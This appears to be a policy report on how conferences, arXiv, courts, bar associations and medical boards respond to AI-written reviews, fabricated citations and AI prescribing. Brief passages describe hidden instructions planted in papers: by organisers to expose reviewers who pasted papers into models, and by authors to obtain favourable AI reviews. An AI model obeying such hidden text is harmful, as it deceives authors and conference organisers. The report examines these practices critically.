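As a control, Emi ran the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector and so has an interest in the result, but this was the right test to run, and it makes it unlikely that most of the 21% were false alarms.

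AI-written reviews gave higher scores on average, which Emi took as a sign that reviewers were delegating their judgement as well as their writing. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that earlier analyses had found the opposite. It also describes authors who withdrew a promising paper after two very negative reviews that Pangram rated 100% AI-generated. Another reviewer complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the model had failed to read the figures.

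Emi wanted to measure the problem, not to punish individuals. ICLR's organisers did threaten penalties, but said they would use detectors only to decide which cases area chairs should examine. In reviews, they looked for false claims, fabricated references and other signs of very poor quality. A bland, error-free review written by a chatbot would have been hard to punish on that basis.

The figures of 21% and 1% measure different things. ICLR allowed some AI use, while ICML counted only copied reviews by people who had accepted a ban, as a share of all its reviews. ICML received about 80,000 reviews. If half were under the ban, reviewers had copied a fifth of those from a model, and the model had included the phrases 80% of the time, the check would have caught roughly 6,400 reviews, eight times as many as it did. Perhaps most people who agreed to the ban kept to it. But the method was publicly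 known for almost the entire review period, so some offenders may have evaded the check.

### Why ICML could enforce its ban

One explanation for ICML's success is that it planted the evidence in advance and took away something the offenders valued. The first half of this holds up well, because the organisers had chosen the phrases themselves and did not have to infer anything from a reviewer's style. Even if only one reviewer in a thousand had cheated, almost everyone flagged would have been guilty.

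However, the planted phrases were useful as evidence only because the rule was a complete ban. Under Policy B, a reviewer could upload the paper, discuss it with the model and then ask it to polish her own review, so the phrases might have appeared in that review even though she had done nothing wrong. ICML acted only against reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. All of them had chosen the ban or said that either policy was acceptable, so they had little reason to complain that the rule was unreasonable or unclear.

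The penalty explains less. Having a paper rejected is a serious loss at a conference that accepts about one in four, and the policy had warned that this could happen. The threat did not stop 506 people, and nobody knows how many others it deterred. The penalty does show how much freedom a conference has, since ICML, like a prize jury, could reject papers without the formal hearing that an accused lawyer would get.

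### Fabricated references and arXiv's ban

Authors sometimes leave evidence of AI use by citing papers that do not exist, as lawyers have done with court cases. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference among all papers published at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. The detection company GPTZero found fabricated references in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Each of those papers had passed three or more reviewers.

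In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues estimated how common fabricated references were in four large collections of papers. Some references always fail to match a known work because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the excess above that usual level. They projected 146,932 fabricated references for 2025. In August of that year, these made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site. Many papers had a few each, so banning only the worst offenders would not remove most of the fabricated references.

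arXiv first responded to the pressure on its moderators by closing off a whole category of paper. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that the computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A chatbot can produce such papers quickly because they need no new experiments, but the restriction also caught honest authors.

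In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. 404 Media quoted examples of such evidence, including fabricated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise a summary. After the year, banned authors would need a reputable peer-reviewed venue to accept a paper before they could post it on arXiv.

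arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Only some suspended authors must have their work peer-reviewed first, and the restriction typically ends after three such papers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

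This is a responsibility rule, since authors may use AI as long as they check what it produces. Proving one breach is easy, but proving thousands takes a lot of work, and arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) quotes the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson, who doubted that arXiv could judge every case and answer every appeal. He added that authors would have little reason to change if arXiv punished only a few of them.

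### Catching only the careless

ICML's organisers conceded that their check was easy to avoid and might catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses" of AI. A reviewer could have avoided it by paraphrasing the model's answer or by finding and removing the hidden text. arXiv's ban also misses careful people, but that is much less of a problem because an author who looks up every reference before posting has done what arXiv wants. A reviewer who paraphrases a chatbot's verdict has still broken ICML's ban, and the authors still get an AI-generated assessment of their work.

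Hidden instructions will probably also become less effective. Criminals use them to hijack AI systems, so developers train models to ignore them. As models get better at this, the instructions will expose fewer reviewers who use AI. Authors have tried using hidden instructions to get favourable reviews, which ICLR treats as attempted collusion. Sigurðsson said that arXiv's own tools had a "short useful lifetime" because AI changes and users adapt.

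Catching careless reviewers is still worthwhile, since someone who pastes in a review without noticing two odd phrases probably did not read it closely. To catch more careful users, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* says that anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review must also submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the model. If the final review differs substantially from the original, this counts as misrepresentation, and the reviewer may lose all their papers.

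This gives organisers much better evidence about reviewers who admit using AI, but dishonest reviewers can leave the box empty. NeurIPS's logged model might reduce the temptation to hide AI use, because reviewers with an approved tool have less reason to open another chatbot. However, the log would not show whether they had opened one.

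## Bar associations and courts: lawyers answerable for AI errors

A lawyer may use AI to research, draft or edit almost anything, but she is as responsible for the result as if she had written every word herself. arXiv holds authors responsible for their references in a similar way, but courts can impose much harsher penalties. In 2026, courts and tribunals suspended lawyers in California, Ohio and Ontario who had cited nonexistent cases and misled a court about those citations.

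### Old duties and a new tool

In July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains what the association's existing model rules require of lawyers who use generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but many states cite it as a baseline, according to NetForLawyers' list of state guidance, *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026).

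In the committee's view, competence requires a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do. How closely a lawyer must check the output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a program to summarise hundreds of contracts may not have to read them all if she has already tested the program on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

The duty of confidentiality forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's affairs without the client's informed consent. Suppose a lawyer is representing the owner of a bakery in its sale. The owner is asking $6 million but has told her privately that he would accept $4 million. She pastes her notes into a free chatbot and asks it to draft a reply to the buyer. If the company behind the chatbot trains its models on what users type, the lower figure could appear in an answer to somebody else. Under the opinion,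 she needs the owner's informed consent before she puts his information into a tool that learns from its users. A general clause in her standard contract would not be enough, because she has to explain the risk to him. She could instead leave out the figures.

A lawyer must tell a client that she uses AI if the client asks, or if the program's output will influence an important decision, such as whether to settle. West Virginia's disciplinary board goes further and advises lawyers to get written consent before they use AI on a case.

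Senior lawyers must also supervise how others in the firm use AI. The committee expects them to set clear policies on permitted uses and train their staff. Anyone who files a document in court owes the judge candour, so they must check AI-drafted citations and arguments before filing and correct any false statement that gets through.

The last duty is to charge reasonable fees. Suppose a lawyer bills $300 an hour and used to charge $1,500 for a routine motion that took her five hours. She now spends 15 minutes giving a program the facts and 75 minutes checking and rewriting its draft. She may bill $450 for that hour and a half, but she may not bill for the three and a half hours she saved. She also may not charge the client for time spent learning a tool that she will use regularly, as Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, notes in its guide to the opinion.

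States disagree about flat fees. If the same lawyer had agreed in advance to charge $1,500 for the motion, the committee thought keeping the whole sum might be unreasonable. Under Virginia's 2025 opinion, she need not reduce a flat fee just because AI made her faster, as long as the total is reasonable. The Texas ethics committee tells lawyers not to charge for time saved.

Authorities will struggle to enforce some of these duties. A client who receives a bill for five hours cannot see that the work took one and a half, and nobody may ever learn that the bakery's price went into a chatbot. A brief, however, goes to a judge and to an opponent who has good reason to look for mistakes, which is probably why almost all known discipline over AI concerns court filings.

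### California's guidance on AI agents

The 2024 opinion deals mainly with programs that answer a request and stop. Since then, lawyers have begun to use AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks without a person prompting each step. In August 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider what further guidance was needed. The bar's trustees approved a revision on 14 May 2026, according to the bar's *Ethics & Technology Resources*.

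The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replaces a 2023 version. Lawyers must not let an AI agent give legal advice, decide substantive legal questions, or prepare and file court papers without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review". A lawyer must approve every document before it goes to a court, and an agent may not communicate with the court on its own. Lawyers must provide more oversight when they give a system more autonomy, and they must reassess the system periodically because suppliers change the underlying models.

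The guidance also covers what information an agent can access. A chatbot receives only what a lawyer types into it, but a firm may connect an agent to its email, calendars and client files. An agent told to answer one client's document requests might draw on a memo from another client's case and send it to the other side. Lawyers therefore have to limit and monitor this access, and may not let an agent send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review.

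The guidance does not define "meaningful" review. If an agent drafts thirty filings a day, a lawyer could approve them all by skimming each one and clicking a button, but she would exercise little judgement. Reading them carefully would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save. California has accepted that loss of time by insisting that professional judgement stays with the lawyer.

The state's supreme court also asked for changes to the binding rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add to the official comments on six of them. One new comment would clarify that lawyers "reveal" a client's information when they expose it to an AI system that may misuse it, which would settle the question about the bakery. Another would spell out the duty to check that cited authorities exist.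 Dent (2026) pointed out in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* that the proposals would change only the comments, not the text of the rules.

Joe Stephens of Steno, a company that sells services to litigators, criticised the proposals in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*. His complaint has some basis, because the proposed comment on competence requires lawyers to review a system's "output". Review works for a draft, which a lawyer can correct before anyone else sees it, but it works less well for an agent, whose mistake may be an email it has already sent. The practical guidance deals with this problem, but it has less authority than the rules and their comments.

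### The Ninth Circuit's suspensions

Fabricated citations became widely known as a problem in June 2023, when a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Three years later, in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds. Sethi had signed a brief in an asylum case that cited two nonexistent decisions, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed words to two real decisions that do not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point out the fabricated cases in their reply.

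Rounds found the two cases while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct "typographical errors" by substituting two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The real cases had different volume and page numbers and did not support the points in the brief. At the hearing, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, and a few minutes later admitted that somebody might have. A law graduate without a licence had written the brief, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases in it. Both men eventually accepted that AI was probably the source.

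The judges fined each lawyer $2,500, suspended them from practising before the court for six months, and sent the order to the State Bar of California for possible further action. Luckily for the clients, the court had already granted their petition.

The judges reasoned that a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its accuracy, so the breach happens "at the point of signing and filing", whoever or whatever wrote the draft. They stressed that they were not punishing anyone for using AI, so the firm's ban on it was no defence, and the court did not have to establish which program the graduate had used. Sethi and Rounds admitted that they did not normally check the citations in their graduates' drafts, which the judges called "an extraordinary confession". The same reasoning would apply to a lawyer who signed an AI agent's draft without reading the cases.

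The Board of Immigration Appeals, the US Department of Justice body that hears appeals from immigration judges, then suspended Sethi too. This was "reciprocal discipline", in which one authority adopts another's penalty. Under the Board's *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), which became a precedent on 1 October, the suspension covers the same six months, starting on 13 June. It also bars Sethi from the immigration courts and from practice before the Department of Homeland Security. For an immigration lawyer, losing that work may well be worse than losing access to the appeals court.

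Sethi had offered to accept disclosure or verification requirements instead. He argued that there was a real dispute about whether he had knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit, and that his clients would suffer. The board found the claims about his clients speculative. Its regulations presume that it will follow a federal court's suspension, and they do not count anyone under such an order as an attorney. These rules make it hard for a lawyer to reopen the facts after one court has ruled against him.

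### Ohio and Ontario

On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the AI part of the case began with a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. The city told the federal judge that Wilson's brief cited four cases that did not exist. When the judge ordered her to produce them, she submitted 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing on whether to hold her in contempt, she offered three other cases and did not admit that she had used AI until the judge asked. In October 2025, the federal court ordered her to pay $7,500. She had paid none of it by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

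Her indefinite suspension was not for AI use alone. The Cleveland Metropolitan Bar Association's complaint covered five client matters, and Ohio's court might well have suspended her even if she had never used a chatbot. In one of those matters, a couple with a leaking commercial roof won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. The federal penalty is only about 1% of the more than $647,000 she owes in total.

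Jisuh Lee, a Toronto sole practitioner with a 30-year career and a spotless record, filed a written argument in a family case that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Justice Frederick Myers could not find several of them. According to *‘Out of character’* (Mach, 2026), Lee first denied using ChatGPT, then told the judge that her staff had used it without her knowledge. She repeated the claim about her staff to the Law Society of Ontario, which regulates the province's lawyers. She had written the argument herself and had employed no associate since 2020.

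In July 2026, the Law Society Tribunal suspended Lee for six months, as she and the Law Society had jointly proposed, and ordered her to pay the Law Society $10,000. The tribunal was "concerned" about her "reckless reliance" on invented cases but "extremely troubled" by her lies. It also found her remorseful and noted that she had kept working for a client with little money after Legal Aid withdrew its funding. She still faces contempt proceedings.

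### The price of the error and the price of the lie

Justice Myers's first reaction shows roughly what consequences Lee might have faced for the error alone. When he still believed that her staff were to blame, he accepted her apology and her promise to take at least six hours of courses in ethics and technology, and remarked that she had already suffered a public shaming. The contempt case resumed only after she admitted that her account was false. The comparison is imperfect because she had first attributed the mistake to someone else, but the outcomes differed greatly.

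The Ninth Circuit said its discipline, including the suspension, was severe because of the lawyers' "repeated failure of candor", and that a prompt confession might have led to lighter discipline. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, made a similar point in February 2026 when it fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the federal appeals court in Denver called another lawyer reckless for failing to check her citations but thanked her for being open about it.

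Two other cases complicate the pattern. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem. *Beyond the Mirage*, from the New York State Bar Association, puts the penalty at only $5,000. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, both sides cited invented cases. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two from her district for two years because they were "blindly relying on technology", as quoted by the law firm Steptoe.

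| Case | After the fake citations came to light | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Crabill*, Colorado, 2023 | Lawyer falsely blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Fletcher*, Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Lawyer was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *LNU*, Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Lawyers blamed typing errors and denied AI use | $2,500 each and six months' suspension |
| Lee, Ontario, 2026 | Lawyer falsely blamed her staff | Six months' suspension and $10,000 |
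| *Withers*, Mississippi, 2026 | Judge faulted "blindly relying on technology" | Four lawyers removed, two of them barred for two years |

Some courts impose no penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy case in which a judge on the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, found "an astonishing number" of erroneous and even hallucinated citations in one side's brief and wanted to penalise the lawyer. The other judges only reminded the lawyer to take care.

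The most severe penalties are for lying about an error, which is also harder to prove than the error itself. Anyone with a legal database can establish that "Eduardo v. Garland" does not exist. To show that Sethi and Rounds had lied, the judges had to infer what the two men knew, mainly from how implausible their explanation was. A typing error would not turn *Udo* into "Eduardo" and also change the volume and page numbers. The inference seems sound, but Sethi continued to contest that part of the case.

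Lenient treatment of honest lawyers gives them a reason to confess after someone has spotted the problem. It gives less reason to a lawyer who notices a fake citation that nobody else has seen. Reporting it would bring embarrassment and perhaps a fine, while she may face no penalty if she keeps quiet, since opponents do not always check. The risk of suspension gives her a reason to report it only if she thinks someone will check.

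### Who files fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI-invented material in April 2025. His database held 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

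Charlotin's entries are decisions rather than convictions, and many record only a warning. He includes a case if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. He does not try to count fake citations that no judge discussed. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 suspected or confirmed UK cases in late October.

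Most of the people who file fake citations are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in a copy of the database from 12 October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Bar associations have no authority over people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose. Judges can strike out their papers or fine them, but often just warn them. Many of these people use a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer, and the threat of punishment does not change that.

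Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the entries, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. These amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. The court had identified the AI tool in only 117 of the 587 entries, which shows that the responsibility rule depends little on knowing which tool was used.

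*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examines 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. About half of the 129 firms and offices in them were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so they would make up a large share even if their lawyers were no more careless than others. Solo lawyers also have nobody else to check their citations, and opponents and judges may trust a large firm's brief enough not to check it. Pfefferkorn's figures cannot separate these explanations.

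Judges and arbitrators have made the same mistake. Charlotin lists a Québec arbitration award that a court annulled because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Georgia's supreme court set aside a trial judge's order in a case with invented citations and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Invented law can end up in a ruling if neither the other side nor the judge checks it.

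### Whether sanctions have slowed it

Sanctions did not at first stop lawyers from filing AI errors. In Charlotin's database, American entries involving lawyers went from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and reached 361 by mid-October 2026. The rise came after the publicity over *Mata*, the American Bar Association's opinion and dozens of state guides. Some of the increase reflects better record-keeping, since Charlotin started only in 2025 and judges have learned what to look for, but that can hardly explain a fifteenfold rise from 2024 to 2025.

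A penalty cannot deter somebody who does not know about the danger. Jisuh Lee told the Law Society that she did not know AI invented cases until Justice Myers confronted her in the spring of 2025, almost two years after *Mata*. Pfefferkorn concluded that some lawyers never read the stories about other lawyers' fake citations and then make the same mistake.

The number of cases began falling in 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was 117 when Robert's article appeared in late November, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200. The later figures do not support the claim in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* that there was "no sign of receding" after the first quarter, when American federal courts alone had more than 220 cases.

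The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because cases reach the database late. The four quarterly figures for 2026 total 1,390, leaving 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then, raising the total for those years by about a third. If the same happens with 2026, the latest quarters will rise most, since he has had the least time to find their cases.

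Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools. He regards hallucination as mostly a technical problem and thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". Penalties may have helped too. American courts imposed at least $145,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*. The best-known suspensions came too late to explain much of the fall so far. Wilson filed her brief in spring 2025 and received her federal penalty that October. With delays of that length, most decisions from summer 2026 concern documents that lawyers filed before the Ninth Circuit's order in June.

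Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves could separate the two explanations. Both groups have better tools now, but only lawyers risk their licences. If cases involving lawyers fell much faster, deterrence would be the likely reason. Charlotin's quarterly totals combine the two groups, so they cannot be used for this comparison.

Growing use of AI makes the decline in cases more impressive. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of respondents used AI. Hicks cites a survey by the news service Law360 Pulse in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of AI-assisted filings also grew by a fifth while cases fell from 462 to 376 a quarter, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing fell by about a third. Students are a poor guide to the whole profession, so the real figure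 could be quite different, but there is no obvious reason why lawyers would be using AI less. Rising use also weakens the 2025 evidence against sanctions, because some of that year's increase in cases came from more lawyers using the tools.

The database may also miss the errors that are replacing fake cases. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points on the client's behalf or relied on decisions that higher courts had set aside. A brief with these errors may cite only real cases. The Ninth Circuit thought inaccuracies of this kind "may prove more dangerous to our profession" than fabricated cases, because judges and opponents are less likely to notice them. In tests from 2024, specialised legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the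 time. The tools have improved since then, but a wrong account of a real case is still hard to tell from poor legal reasoning.

The Free Law Project offers a free tool that looks up whether a cited case exists, and developers can use another of its services to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Because these tools make fake citations easy to catch before filing, it is hard to excuse submitting one. Somebody still has to read each case to find out whether it supports the point.

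### Orders to disclose AI use

Some judges responded to the early cases by requiring lawyers to say whether they had used AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Other judges issued orders with different wording. California's guidance tells lawyers to look up each court's requirements.

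Appeals courts have been less willing to set rules for AI use. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all its cases but declined to adopt it. The Ninth Circuit's advisory committee noted in December 2025 that the court's rules "do not directly regulate the process" by which a lawyer produces a filing.

The main argument against disclosure orders is that lawyers already have the relevant duties. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for every citation in it, and she is in breach if she cites a fake case, whether or not she disclosed using AI. In its 2026 opinion in *United States v. Farris*, quoted by the American think tank AEI, the Sixth Circuit wrote that the duties of competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys use". A New York State Bar Association task force similarly concluded in 2024 that strictly applying the existing rules would be enough for the time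 being.

Disclosure also becomes less useful to judges as AI spreads. The State Bar of California observes that ordinary research and document software now includes AI, sometimes without a label. If nearly every lawyer has to disclose AI use, disclosure no longer helps a judge decide which briefs to check. A lawyer may also deny using AI in good faith and be wrong. Sethi's firm prohibited AI, so he might have sworn that his brief contained none.

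Supporters of a required declaration can point out that lawyers like Jisuh Lee did not know they had to check for invented cases. A form that a lawyer must sign before each filing would reach people who never read ethics opinions. Pfefferkorn thought the message might not get through until every court required lawyers to declare that they understood AI's fallibility, and every state bar required training on it. She still expected some lawyers to sign the declaration and then file invented cases. Few authors follow journals' disclosure rules, which gives little reason to expect more from a declaration in court.

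It is better for courts to require a statement about the citations than one about AI use. One state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Such a statement adds nothing to a lawyer's legal duty, but it makes her think about the citations just before she files them. It also applies equally to people without a lawyer, who have no professional duties and may not know that a chatbot can make up a case.

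The Ninth Circuit imposed disclosure as a penalty on a firm it no longer trusted. For two years, every lawyer at Sethi's firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used generative AI and, if so, which tool. The signer must also certify that she has personally reviewed the filing and that its citations and quotations refer to real authorities. The firm's lawyers had blamed typing errors and denied using AI, and the sworn statements will make it much harder for them to do so again.

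## Medical boards: doctors' responsibility and AI that prescribes

American doctors, like lawyers, may use AI and must answer for the result. A court can look up a lawyer's citations in a database, but a medical board has little besides a doctor's own notes to show whether she thought about a program's advice. Boards face a harder problem when an AI system does work that the law otherwise reserves for licensed people. Utah has let one renew prescriptions since January 2026, and the state's own Medical Licensing Board has objected.

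### The federation's 2024 report

FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) applies the boards' existing standards to AI. Boards regulate doctors, not their tools, so the doctor is "ultimately responsible" for using AI and should answer for any harm. Boards should scrutinize the use of AI more closely the more the tool's work resembles the practice of medicine, so a program that books appointments needs little scrutiny.

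The federation regards AI as support for a doctor's decision and expects her to have a reason whether or not she follows its advice. Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner for a 76-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. If the doctor agrees, she should be able to explain why his risk of a stroke outweighs his risk of bleeding. If she disagrees because he had a bleeding ulcer last month, she should record that reason and be ready to defend her choice if he has a stroke. A doctor who accepts the advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care, the level expected of a competent doctor, "no matter how positive the outcome may be".

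On paper, the federation's standard is stricter than the responsibility rule for lawyers. Courts have punished lawyers over filings that contained errors, but a doctor could breach the standard by giving the right treatment without thinking.

The federation would not ban "black box" tools, which reach their recommendations in ways too complex for anyone to follow. But it says a doctor who uses one should still offer a reasonable interpretation of its output and explain why acting on it meets the standard of care. Doctors should also tell patients when and how they use AI, get consent before applying a tool to a patient's care, and check any notes that AI drafts. Inadequate records were already the basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019.

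### Who should answer for a mistake

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, objected within weeks. Its president, Jesse Ehrenfeld, told a Stanford meeting that the federation had created a new duty and wanted doctors to be "solely liable" for harm (Payne, 2024, *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*). The AMA preferred "shared liability".

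*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution for one of the AMA's sections, reprints the association's policy, which places liability on whoever is best positioned to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. Under the policy, a hospital should bear the liability if it makes doctors use a system and this stops them from reducing the risk. Developers of autonomous systems for diagnosis or treatment should accept liability for failures and carry insurance. A doctor who had no reason to suspect a problem with a tool should not be liable for how it performs.

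Suppose a hospital buys a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it misses the condition in a child because the developer trained it almost entirely on data from adults. The developer knew what was in the training data and the hospital could have asked, but the doctor on duty had no way to find out. If she alone is held responsible, the developer and the hospital have little reason to fix the program.

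However, the doctor was the only one of the three who saw the child. If she could blame the program, she would have less reason to examine him carefully. The AMA's principle can account for this, because it would hold her liable for errors she was best placed to catch. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide, case by case, who was best placed to catch the error. That depends partly on how well doctors can spot mistakes by programs that perform as well as or better than they do.

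The two sides were partly talking about different things, since a board can discipline only the doctor, whereas courts can divide damages among a doctor, a hospital and a developer. But the AMA had grounds for concern. Kristi Kung, a health-care lawyer, told Payne that the standard of care matters both to boards and in malpractice suits, so guidance written for boards could be used against doctors in court. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, was also surprised by the emphasis on doctors. He thought some liability should fall on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly, and on developers, although he saw obstacles to suing them.

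### The federation's policies since 2024

In May 2026 the federation's delegates adopted reports on the oversight of clinical decision-making and on trends in prescribing and dispensing, and a report from its ethics committee. Any of these could discuss AI, but FSMB labels only the 2024 report as its AI policy in its list of public policies.

The same month, the FSMB acknowledged in *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) that companies were "testing the boundaries" of AI in diagnosis and prescribing. The workgroup will write a report with recommendations or model guidelines for boards, especially on AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. It will review the 2024 policy, safety evidence, AI services sold directly to patients and the state programs that waive rules for AI companies. Sherman expects the report to reach the delegates in April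 2027.

Most boards have done little so far. Sherman reviewed public minutes from 63 boards and found that 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023. He judged most to be only at the stage of "awareness". New Mexico has a standing subcommittee on AI, and North Dakota has bought an AI tool to help with its investigations.

### Why breaches seldom come to light

Neither the federation's two documents nor Sherman's review mentions a board disciplining a doctor over AI. In July 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations sent the federation a letter about AI in medicine, and it cites no case either, though one would have strengthened it. A case may still exist, since the federation has 69 member boards and each handles its own discipline. Some doctors have very likely followed AI's advice without a reason, since 81% of doctors in a national survey reported in June 2026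 used AI.

One cause is that boards depend heavily on complaints. No opponent checks a patient's chart for errors, as one does a lawyer's brief, and the patient may not know that a program was involved. Even a justified complaint may not reveal the AI, because a wrong dose suggested by a program looks the same as one chosen by a doctor, and a board can discipline the doctor without asking about software. Some AI cases may therefore be recorded as ordinary negligence. Sherman asked regulators whether their current complaint process would recognise an AI-related complaint.

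The breach is also hard to prove. A doctor who accepted a recommendation without thinking can write a rationale later, or ask the same program to write one. The federation therefore wants developers to build tools that boards can audit, and Public Citizen argues that discipline is much less effective without preserved logs. A log showing that a doctor approved 60 recommendations in four minutes would be much better evidence than her notes.

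Wrongly rejecting AI advice is easier to prove, because the device may have a record of its warnings. Cohen told Payne that a doctor's lawyer would not want a jury to hear that the doctor had ignored several alerts that could have saved the patient. The federation also says that a doctor who disagrees with the AI should document her reason, while one who agrees should only be prepared to give hers. Both put some pressure on doctors to follow the program's recommendations, which is the opposite of what the federation wants.

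### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

The federation's standard assumes that a doctor makes the decision. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. One applicant, Doctronic, runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. It proposed that its AI renew prescriptions.

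Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the prescription renewal service went live in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start or change a treatment, or handle controlled substances.

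A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. The charge is $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore.

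Doctors check less as the pilot proceeds. Utah signed a similar agreement with Legion Health in April 2026 for a narrow set of psychiatric drugs, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set numerical pass marks for Legion, but Doctronic's agreement has none.

| Phase | When a doctor reviews | Doctronic | Legion |
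|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement |
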